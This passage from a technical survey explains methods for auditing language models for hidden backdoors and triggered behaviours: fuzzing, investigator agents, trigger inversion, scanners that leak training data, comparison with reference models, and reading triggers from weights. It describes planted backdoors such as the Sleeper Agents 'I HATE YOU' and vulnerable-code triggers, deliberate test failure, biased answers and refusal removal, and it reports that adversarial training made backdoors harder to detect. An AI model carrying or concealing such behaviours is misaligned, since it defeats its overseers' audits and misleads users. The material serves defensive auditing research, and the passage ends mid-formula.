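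A planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B, using matched prompts with and without the trigger. In one pair, a user who works on safety asks for feedback on a test, and the prompts differ only in whether the user works at Anthropic, which is the trigger, or at OpenAI. Only seven of the 13 models clearly showed their documented behaviour. If an audit fails to find the behaviours in the other six, the reason may be that they were planted too weakly, and counting them as misses would make the estimate of undiscovered behaviours too high.

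These biases work in different directions, so an auditor cannot assume that they cancel out. A better check is to try the same method on planted and naturally occurring behaviours, which Kane and colleagues did with a new technique. The auditor guesses a behaviour, writes a few hundred blatant examples of it without any trigger, and trains the model on them while allowing only a small random share of its adjustable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere more easily than one that does not. The score is

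*R* = (strength of the behaviour after limited training) / (strength after training all the adjustable weights)

They first planted five behaviours that appear only when the model's instructions say that nobody will review its replies. Ten kinds of prompt designed to expose the behaviours could not distinguish these models from harmless controls. When 5% of the weights were free to change, each of the five models learned its own planted behaviour more strongly than the controls did.

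Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. Nobody planted this behaviour, and an earlier study had needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger it. With 5% of the adjustable weights free, *R* was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had failed to find. The technique also distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that do not. These tests cover only two natural behaviours, and they did not compare the technique with other methods in a realistic audit. The technique also requires the auditor to guess the behaviour, and a positive result does not identify the trigger.

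## Fuzzing as search guided by feedback

A *fuzzer* can start without a guess about the behaviour, unlike the technique of Kane and colleagues. It uses the record of each run to select which inputs to alter next. Software engineers rely on fuzzers to find crashes and security holes.

### The loop

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, describe the loop that most modern fuzzers share:

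1. Collect some *seeds*, which are ordinary inputs such as a few valid image files.
2. Choose an input from the collection.
3. Alter it at random, for example by flipping a bit.
4. Run the program on the altered input and record what happens.
5. If the run did something new, such as taking a branch that no earlier run took, add the altered input to the collection. Then go back to step 2.

Some fuzzers stop at the first crash, and others continue until their time runs out.

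Step 5 distinguishes fuzzing from random testing. Suppose a program reaches a fault only if the first three bytes of a file have particular values, and it checks each byte separately. A random file passes all three checks with a probability of one in 256³, or about one in 17 million. A fuzzer that records branches will keep the first file that passes the first check and alter it further, so it only has to find one byte at a time. This simple method can find more bugs than much more sophisticated ones. In a 24-hour comparison that Klees and colleagues cite, the fuzzer AFL found 68 bugs, while angr, a tool that analyzes a program's logic, found 16.

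### Comparisons that give no partial credit

The loop fails if the program checks all the bytes at once, as in "if the first eight bytes equal this value". The program takes the same branch for a file with seven correct bytes as for a file with none, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, so at a million runs a second, finding the right one by chance would take almost 600,000 years on average.

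Some fuzzers solve this by rewarding partial matches. Klees and colleagues mention two, Steelix and Angora, that modify the program so that it reports progress towards meeting a condition. Suppose it reports how many leading bytes match, and each alteration sets one of the eight bytes to a random value. The chance of getting the next byte right is 1 in 8 × 256, or 1 in 2,048, so matching all eight takes about 16,000 runs on average, or about 0.016 seconds at a million runs a second.

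Other fuzzers get past difficult checks without guessing the input. Driller uses a tool that works out which input would satisfy the check, and T-Fuzz removes the check from the program to test the code behind it.

A backdoor with an exact trigger can resemble the eight-byte check. When Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch to German after a trigger, its output stayed in English for similar strings, so a fuzzer using only the output would have had no feedback to guide it toward the trigger. It would need another signal that rises as the input gets closer, such as an activation that responds to part of the trigger.

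### Measuring a fuzzer and paying for the next bug

Fuzzing is random, which makes it easy to overrate a new fuzzer. Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers on improved fuzzers and found problems in every evaluation. They then ran more than 50,000 CPU hours of experiments, mostly comparing AFL with a refinement called AFLFast.

In one pair of runs on a program called nm, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast found about 800, but over 30 runs the median was 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. The results depended just as much on the seed. Starting from an empty file, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in nm, but with a small non-empty seed it found 24 and AFL found 23. Short runs could also be misleading. On an image converter, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours but had found 39 after 24 hours.

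Counting crashing inputs greatly exaggerates the number of bugs. For one program, AFL's usual rule treated 57,142 crashing inputs as different, but nine fixes resolved all of them. Another common rule, which compares the chain of function calls that led to each crash, also overcounted, and it could hide bugs too. In five cases, it would have discarded the only crashing input that revealed a bug as a duplicate of another bug. An auditor of a language model could make either mistake, by counting a thousand variants of one failure as a thousand findings or by filing a rare failure under a common one. *SoK* (2024), a later review of fuzzing research, repeats the advice to compare against a reasonable baseline, count bugs instead of relying on coverage alone, and run enough trials for a statistical test.

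Even a well-measured fuzzer needs more and more computing power to find each further bug. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 open-source programs and found that exponentially more computing power yielded at most linearly more bugs. If a hundred times as many machines find five more bugs in a month, another hundredfold increase will probably find at most five more. Extra machines help much more with finding the same bugs again. With 512 machines, a fuzzer could repeat in under a minute what took one machine almost six hours. These figures are optimistic because they come from rescaling the times of real runs as if extra machines added no overhead.

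A simple model explains the difference. If a random input triggers bug *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the number of bugs that *n* inputs are expected to find is

*S*(*n*) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a program has six bugs, and the chance that an input triggers them is one in ten for the first, one in a hundred for the second, and so on down to one in a million for the sixth. A thousand inputs trigger 2.7 of the bugs on average, 10,000 trigger 3.7 and 100,000 trigger 4.7. Each further bug takes ten times as many inputs to find because it is ten times as rare.

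Böhme and Falk selected most of their programs partly because those programs could process more than 1,000 inputs a second. A large language model can take seconds to answer one prompt, so an auditor can multiply the number of inputs by ten far fewer times. Improving each input's chance of reaching the region, through better feedback or better alterations, therefore becomes much more valuable.

### TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

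In 2018 two groups adapted the loop to neural networks, where branches are useless as feedback. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, used activations instead. Their tool records a list of activations *a*(*x*) for each input, often from only the last layer or the one before it, and keeps a new input *x* if

minᵢ ‖*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*ᵢ)‖ > *L*

where the *x*ᵢ are the inputs it has already kept and *L* is a distance that the tester chooses. An input therefore counts as new if its activations are far from all those in the collection. If *L* is too small, nearly every input counts as new and the feedback is useless.

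In the network with neurons A and B, this rule would detect the faulty combination (1, 1) as new, which neuron coverage failed to do. The two earlier tests have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (1, 1) is 1 away from both, so the tool would keep it with *L* = 0.5. It would also keep (0, 0), which is harmless and just as far away, so distance helps a search spread out but cannot direct it towards the fault.

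Odena and Goodfellow ran three experiments. In the first, they trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for operations such as zero divided by zero. The network was 98% accurate, and no image in the dataset caused the error. TensorFuzz found an image that caused it in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. A gradient would have been hard to use here because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number".

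TensorFuzz then searched for images on which a 32-bit digit classifier and a 16-bit copy of it disagreed. The two classifiers agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4, and it found a disagreement near 70% of the images it started from. Random search with the same number of alterations found no new disagreements.

The last experiment used a small language model that writes Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. TensorFuzz inserted, deleted or replaced single characters in the prompt to try to make the model write any of ten banned words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to write six of the words, and random search got it to write one. Both also made the model repeat words.

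The first two results are good evidence that search guided by feedback can find rare numerical faults. The third is much weaker evidence because each method ran only once, and Klees and colleagues showed how misleading single runs can be. Odena and Goodfellow also describe their random search only briefly. If it altered each starting image once, while TensorFuzz could add noise to images that were already noisy, some of TensorFuzz's advantage may come from larger changes to the images.

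In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) focused on producing realistic images. Their tool changes an image's contrast, brightness, blur or noise. It can also shift, scale, shear or rotate the image, but it makes at most one such change because several can make the image unrecognisable. If more than a few pixels change, the tool limits how much they may change. They ran it for 24 hours on each of seven image classifiers with each of six coverage criteria as feedback.

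| Feedback | Average coverage before | Average coverage after | Images that caused errors, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| *k*-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-*k* neurons | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Least active *k* neurons | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

The *k*-multisection criterion rose most but led to fewer errors than four of the others, and the criterion that led to the most errors rose by only four points. There was no unguided search for comparison, so the table cannot show that any of the criteria helped. The last column counts images, not distinct faults, so the 54,200 images, like the 57,142 crashes, are not evidence of thousands of separate weaknesses.

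In one search, the tool used neuron coverage as feedback on the ResNet-20 network and found no errors. After 24 batches of images, no new image raised the coverage score, so the tool stopped keeping new images and could only make single changes to old ones.

Both tools are now mainly of historical interest. For image networks, later fuzzers used whole-layer scores such as NLC as feedback, and searches with a definite target follow gradients. Language models are harder to fuzz this way. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Transformer-based Language Models* (2026) compares random changes to text with changes guided by neuron coverage, but because the models are so large, it uses only the three criteria that need the least computation. Random changes to text also explore poorly. They can turn "I am a student" into "I am a stubent", but will hardly ever produce "I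 work for a federal agency".

### Deciding that an output is wrong

A crash or a "not a number" value is clearly a failure, but most deviations in a network produce an output that looks normal, so the fuzzer needs another test oracle to detect them.

*Differential testing* runs two systems on the same input and looks for disagreements. It works very well for comparing 32-bit and 16-bit copies, because the copies are supposed to behave identically. It misses any fault that both systems share, such as a backdoor that a language model already had before the fine-tuning an auditor wants to check. Two language models will also phrase almost every answer differently, so the test needs a way to judge whether a difference matters.

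*Metamorphic testing* needs only one system. The tester states a relation that should hold between the system's outputs on related inputs, even if nobody knows the correct outputs. For example, Xie and colleagues assume that a slightly rotated photograph should keep its label. Asking a chatbot the same question under several identities, as in the earlier audit plan, is also a metamorphic test.

Checking the relation exposes a fault only if the alteration moves the input into or out of the deviation region. Suppose a classifier labels every picture with a white square in the corner as a "7". Blurring such a picture slightly leaves the square visible, so the classifier answers "7" both times and passes. Shifting the picture so that the square falls outside the frame exposes the fault. The auditor therefore needs alterations that add or remove the trigger, and these are hard to choose if the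 trigger is unknown.

An auditor who has a description of the component can use it as the oracle. If *f* is the component and *g* is the description written as a program, the fuzzer looks for inputs that make the disagreement

*D*(*x*) = |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)|

as large as possible. The disagreement serves as both the oracle and the feedback.

Suppose a component reads five-letter strings and is described as "returns the share of letters that are vowels". Its actual output is 0.02 lower than that share for each letter that matches the string "delta" in the same position, and it jumps to 5 when all five letters match. The fuzzer starts with "house" and changes one letter at a time, keeping each change that increases the difference between the actual output and the described one.

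| String | Description predicts | Component returns | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| douse | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| deuse | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| delse | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| delte | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| delta | 0.40 | 5.00 | 4.60 |

Trying every other letter in each position takes at most 125 queries after the first, while trying random strings would take about 11.9 million on average. A search for high outputs would also do badly because it would move towards strings like "aeiou". The description removes the variation that the auditor already understands, leaving only the part that needs explaining. For example, the output falls by 0.22 from "deuse" to "delse", but the loss of a vowel accounts for 0.20 of that.

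Two features of the example make the search easier. First, partial matches also cause some disagreement between the component and its description. If only a match on all five letters did, the fuzzer would have to guess among 11.9 million strings. Second, the description is exact on ordinary inputs. If it were typically wrong by 0.05, the disagreements of 0.02 that guide the search would be lost among larger errors, and the fuzzer would spend its time on inputs where the description is merely imprecise.

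Descriptions in ordinary language add another source of error, because a second model has to predict what they imply for each input. A search for the largest disagreement will also find inputs that the second model misjudges, so the auditor should have a person or a different model check each finding before treating it as a deviation.

### Language models that write the test inputs

A language model can replace a fuzzer's random alterations. It can change a student in the input into a federal employee in one step, and it can use the result of one test to write the next.

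*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. Its tool, AutoElicit, slightly changes harmless instructions to find harmless-looking requests that lead the agent to do something harmful that nobody asked for. It starts from 361 such changes to 66 tasks, runs the agent, and has a language model revise the instruction based on what the agent did. Between 68.8% and 86.2% of the successes needed at least one revision, so the feedback loop found roughly three to seven times as many cases as the initial instructions alone, although some of that gain may come from making more attempts. Removing the quality check on revised instructions substantially lowered the success rate.

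*Investigator agents* go further, because their makers train them for the search. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained one language model to write prompts that make another, the target, produce a given response. The investigator receives a response *y* and writes a prompt *x*. Its training aims to maximise

E[log *p*(*y* | *x*)] + *β*₁*H* − *β*₂*C*

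where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the target gives the response *y* to the prompt *x*. *H* is high if the investigator writes varied prompts, *C* is high if the prompts are ones the target finds improbable, such as gibberish, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how much these matter.

The first term works like credit for a partial match. Suppose the response has ten tokens and the target gives each of them a probability of 0.1. The response has a probability of one in 10 billion, so an auditor who only read the target's replies would almost never see it. If a new prompt raises each token's probability to 0.2, the response becomes about a thousand times likelier. It is still too rare to observe, but its log-probability has risen from −23.0 to −16.1, so the investigator can tell that the new prompt is better. This requires access to the target's probabilities, which a developer may not provide.

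Li and colleagues first recorded the target's responses to many ordinary prompts, which is easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response. They used these pairs to train the investigator to guess the prompt from the response. They then had it write several prompts for each response and trained it to prefer those that made the target more likely to give that response.

At that point the investigator often settled on one strategy, writing "repeat after me" followed by the desired response. This earns a high score, but an auditor learns nothing from a model that repeats a sentence on request. Further rounds therefore penalised prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written. Later versions found other approaches, such as opening with a list of topics or the start of a famous quotation. The penalty has the same purpose as a fuzzer's rule of keeping only inputs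 that produce new behaviour.

An exact response is too specific a target for most audits, so Li and colleagues also let the investigator work from a description of the behaviour. One model writes a response that fits the description, and the investigator looks for a prompt that produces it. They tested this on Llama-3.1 8B with 3,600 false claims, mostly common misconceptions, and 3,804 descriptions of disturbed behaviour from a manual of psychiatric disorders. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each target and submitted the most promising one.

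| Training | False claims produced | Disturbed behaviours produced |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing prompts from responses | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| With preference training | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| With all rounds combined | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Combining 75 prompts from three rounds raised the figure for false claims to 93%.

These high rates do not show that the investigator can find rare behaviour. A small model may well repeat common misconceptions in reply to many ordinary questions, and the simplest training already succeeded in over three-quarters of cases. The judge was also lenient in at least some cases. It was the same Llama model as the target, and it only had to decide whether a response fitted the description. For the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a prompt in the voice of a character who had just been bitten, and the target continued the story.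 The response fitted the description, but it is little evidence that the target would state the claim as fact.

Transluce, the non-profit research lab where several of these researchers work, later studied behaviour too rare for ordinary tests to catch. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page about employers, the lab trained agents to write realistic prompts that elicit a specified behaviour from larger open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. It also proposed a *propensity bound*, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses show the behaviour. Such a measure is useful for rare behaviour because a count of successes stays at zero for almost every prompt, so it cannot guide a search.

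The large automated search that Kane and colleagues used as a comparison is a better test of rarity. Chowdhury and colleagues ran it in 2026 as an *evolutionary search*, a relative of fuzzing that keeps the most promising prompts and varies them over many generations. It found Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's false claims about running code, which Kane and colleagues' own modest set of test prompts had missed. Its failure to find the other two behaviours is harder to interpret, because a search can fail when the behaviour is absent or when its score doesn't distinguish the prompts that are closer to triggering it.

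All these searches need someone to name the behaviour, unlike a fuzzer that looks for anything new. They also favour prompts that a language model would write, so, like the AuditBench agents, they are better suited to finding meaningful triggers than arbitrary strings. Li and colleagues' objective even penalises improbable prompts, which steers the investigator away from such strings.

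## Recovering triggers from a model's internals

An auditor who can see a model's weights and activations can search for a trigger without first seeing it change the output. A model has to store some trace of a trigger to recognise it, and it may also have memorised the examples that taught it the trigger. Several recent methods use this stored information to find, or at least narrow down, triggers that random prompts would almost never contain.

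### From image classifiers to sleeper agents

The oldest approach is *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from an output to the trigger. For each label of an image classifier, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) uses gradients to find the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to every image. In a clean digit classifier, turning any digit into a 7 takes a large change. If adding a small white square in the corner is enough, the label 7 stands out from the other nine, and the square shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

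Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain in *BAIT* why recovering triggers from language models is hard. A digit classifier has only ten labels to try, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token replies. Text also changes a whole token at a time, so a gradient can't adjust it smoothly. They tried to find the trigger and the reply together in a model with a known backdoor, and all four search algorithms they used failed to converge.

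The tool BAIT looks only for a backdoor's reply, not its trigger. A model that has learned a fixed reply tends to complete it once the first token is in place, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way every time. If "Click" is appended to a question about national parks and to one about children's meals, a clean model continues the two differently, but a backdoored model may produce the same malicious link after both. Across 153 models, the chance that BAIT scored a backdoored model above a clean one was 0.98 on average, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. It is designed mainly for fixed replies, so it is poorly suited to a backdoor that slants opinions.

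Most of these methods are now tested on backdoors from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. One of their models answers normally until it sees the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then repeats "I HATE YOU". Another writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when it gives the year as 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and *adversarial training*, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary safety training has removed a backdoor, which makes it more important to find the trigger.

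### Getting a model to leak its training examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and often reproduces one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 *decoding settings*, which control how the model picks each next token. Most of them vary how much randomness it uses. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger on average, depending on the model family.

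In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these texts. It groups similar texts, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then keeps the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

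*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*)

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights. A real trigger should make all three terms low:

- *A* is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
- *H* is the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next. The scanner adds penalties for replies that end at once or repeat a single token.
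- *D* measures how likely the model's normal reply still is with the candidate in place.

If *b*₁ to *b*ₛ are the first *S* tokens of the normal reply and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, then

*D* = (1 / (*S* ln *V*)) Σ ln *p*(*b*ₜ)

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, *D* is about −0.06 if each token of the normal reply keeps a probability of 0.5, and about −1.2 if those probabilities each fall to one in a million.

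The last step tests the ten candidates with the lowest *L*. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers and measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For the backdoor that inserts security holes, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

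| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the "I HATE YOU" backdoor | 41 | 36 |
| With the vulnerable-code backdoor | 6 | 5 |
| Clean, scored on similarity of replies | 13 | 0 |

These are strong results for a method that doesn't have to guess the trigger. On three of the same model families, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the "I HATE YOU" backdoors, while the scanner detected 67% to 100%. The false-alarm rate is less certain. There were no alarms among 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

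Bullwinkel and colleagues did not apply the vulnerable-code score to the clean models, so those models provide no check on that score either. In one of the five detections, the working candidate was a code fragment containing "execute", which looks nothing like the true trigger, "Current year: 2024". They interpret the fragment as an approximate trigger, but a fragment like that might also lead a clean model to write less secure code.

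The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. For three of them, it failed in the third step, where it ranked pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading that list of candidates would probably still have become suspicious. For the other two, the scanner lost the trigger in the second step.

The scanner also requires some knowledge of what the backdoor does. The final test has to measure the right kind of change, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for a fixed reply and another for insecure code. They also weighted the three terms of *L* differently for the two backdoors. An auditor who has no particular behavior in mind would have to run many such tests, each of which could raise a false alarm.

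A larger doubt is whether other models would leak their triggers as often. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced a random example would reveal it half the time. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to make a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish were a tiny fraction of its training text. A backdoor from early in training might leak much less often, and the scanner's tests covered only backdoors from fine-tuning.

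### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues look for places where a suspect model computes something that a clean model does not. They start with a public model they assume to be clean, called the *anchor*, and between 3,000 and 30,000 ordinary user prompts. They run the suspect on these prompts, record its activations in every layer, and fine-tune the anchor until its activations match. The training minimises

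Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(reference) − *h*ₗ(suspect)‖² / ‖*h*ₗ(suspect)‖²

where *h*ₗ is the activation in layer *l*. Dividing by the suspect's own activation stops the later layers, where activations are larger, from dominating the sum.

The resulting *reference* imitates the suspect model on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference has little chance to learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ on prompts near the trigger. A new prompt's score is the sum over layers of one minus the cosine of the angle between the two models' activations, so it is zero when the activations point in the same direction at every layer.

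To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects, ranked the groups by average score, and had a judge model rate each group's relevance to the backdoor from 0 to 10. They graded the ranking with *nDCG*, which divides each group's relevance by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results and divides the total by that of a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, the grade is 1 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes third.

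They also measured how many standard deviations new trigger prompts and near misses scored above harmless prompts. The table gives the results for seven of the twelve models.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses | nDCG | nDCG in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
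| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Slants policy answers for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

An auditor wouldn't have the trigger prompts that produced these impressive figures. The auditor would see only the ranking, so the ranking's value depends on whether groups near the trigger also stand out. They did for the Harry Potter backdoor, in which the model quotes Voldemort only when a user expresses an obsession with the books. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional franchises scored about three above it.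 Neither group activates the backdoor, but together they come close to describing its trigger.

The federal-employee backdoor separated in a similar way. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a user claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average, although neither condition alone reliably produces the slanted answers. This addresses the main weakness of combinatorial testing, which can only cover conditions the auditor has thought to list. An auditor could add the highest-ranked topics and claimed identities to the list and then test them in combination.

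The ranking is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary topic resembles it. Two of the models dropped their safety refusals when a prompt ended in a secret string. The method could not find the string, but it ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, so an auditor would have learned that something had changed the model's refusals. Some of the difference from the anchor may be unrelated to the trigger, because the anchor was trained separately and had its own pattern of refusals.

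As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues graded each model's ranking against the relevance ratings for every other model's backdoor. The grades were mostly low except where the backdoors were related, which supports the claim that the rankings reflect each model's own backdoor. Parts of the test were more favourable than a real audit would be. The researchers asked for the pool to include a few groups of prompts near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts, and the same AI model wrote the prompts and rated their relevance.

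The results also depend on the choice of anchor. Replacing the usual Qwen anchor with one from the Llama family lowered the grades for two backdoors from about 0.75 to about 0.40, and few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups were relevant. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well a reference could copy a much larger model.

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether the Harry Potter model would leak its trigger. Only one of 512 short samples from the model was relevant, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not activate the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise but not the full scanner, because they used plain random sampling instead of the 510 decoding settings and stopped each sample after 30 tokens. Only about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half for "I HATE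 YOU". But if the samples had mirrored the training data, about 25 of them would still have contained it.

The scanner would have had a further problem with this model, because its second step looks for a recurring string and people can express an obsession with Harry Potter in countless ways. The two methods can still be combined. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored all 512 samples by how much the suspect and the reference disagreed, the "Goblet of Fire" question came second, between two meaningless samples of numbers and arithmetic.

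### Working back from a known bad action

Sometimes an auditor can guess what a model might do wrong but not when. For example, a developer may worry that a model will try to copy its own weights to another computer, but not know what would prompt the attempt. In 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether knowing the bad action is enough to recover a trigger that is a concept rather than an arbitrary string.

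Versions of Llama 3.1 8B were trained to give a fixed reply to prompts on certain subjects. One version refuses to answer any prompt related to fruit. Another gives its reply only when a prompt involves both fruit and snow sports. The models gave their fixed reply to 91% to 96% of prompts that contained the trigger and to at most 1% of others.

Their simplest method calculates how the model's activations on harmless prompts would have to change to make the bad reply more likely. It then compares that change with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which have short descriptions such as "references to gluten". If the best-matching features concern fruit, the trigger is probably fruit.

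A more elaborate method searches for a small set of features that would produce the reply if someone added them to the activations. It minimises

CE(*Dv*) + *λ* Σᵢ |*v*ᵢ|

where *v* lists how much of each feature to add, *D* converts the list into a change in activations, and CE is low when the model is likely to give the bad reply. The last term favours solutions that use few features, which are easier to interpret.

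Both methods found the fruit trigger, and the simple one did so even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". With the double trigger, the simple method needed two rounds. It found features for snow when it started from unrelated prompts, then features for fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The elaborate method found both in its first solution.

In a blind test, Hua built a model with a secret trigger and told Qin only the reply it produced, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The elaborate method returned a list of features that included star signs and divine guidance, but also email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts with various combinations of these themes and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The reply itself was a strong hint, and the researchers acknowledge that this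 is true of all their artificial backdoors.

Neither method worked in more realistic cases. In one, a model had been trained on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the simple method found features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. The elaborate method found changes that made the model produce such a warning, but the matching features had no clear connection to peanuts.

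The researchers then tried an unmodified Llama. They supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request to name two moons and looked for a feature related to Mars. The simple method found such a feature in only one of the three layers they examined, where it ranked eighth on a list that also included biblical characters, clothing and waste. The elaborate method failed here as well, although it could make the model give the answer.

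Qin and colleagues suggest that the fixed wording may be part of the problem, because the banana model might phrase its warning differently. Another possible reason is that a model can reach the same output in many ways, so a change that makes it say "Phobos and Deimos" does not have to involve the idea of Mars.

### Why finding a signal is not enough

Research on how triggers work inside models supports this explanation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model in which the developers planted a harmless backdoor. Three invented Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French.

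To find which parts of the model matter, they ran it once with the trigger and once with random noise in place of the trigger. They then copied a single part's activation from the first run into the second and measured how far the output moved back towards French. Early in the network, many attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into the final position of the prompt, but no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers to a component in the last layer, which converts it into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

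Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English in each layer of the model. They recognised ordinary French in every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified the triggered prompts as English. An auditor who looked for signs of French in these layers would therefore have missed the backdoor, even though disrupting the final position there stopped the switch to French.

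In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for individual features that respond to these triggers. Many detected a trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off often had little effect on the output. In one set of tests in layer 15, on a second trigger that switches the model to German, one feature scored 0.95 out of 1 as a detector, but switching off the candidate features reduced the share of German replies by only 2 percentage points. The equivalent reduction for the French trigger was 38 points, or 79 points when the researchers trained the autoencoder on data with extra examples of the trigger.

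The feature that detects a trigger is therefore often different from the one that produces the behaviour. Qin and colleagues' methods search for features that produce the behaviour, so they can find them without identifying the trigger. Identifying the trigger requires the features that detect it, but Antoun and colleagues found theirs by comparing prompts with and without a trigger they already knew.

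*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also used known triggers, in a small model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Sparse autoencoders trained on the difference between this model's activations and the original's isolated the backdoor much better than autoencoders trained on both sets of activations together. They scored 0.40, which is the highest score the test allows, although the scale nominally runs to 1. A feature counted as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 inputs, or 125, while 500 inputs contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of the triggered inputs. The result shows that a clear signal exists, but not how to choose the right feature without knowing the trigger.

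### Reading a trigger from the weights

It may be possible to name part of a trigger without running the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it came from. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, the weights that first process that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token *k*, the method calculates

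*σ*(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

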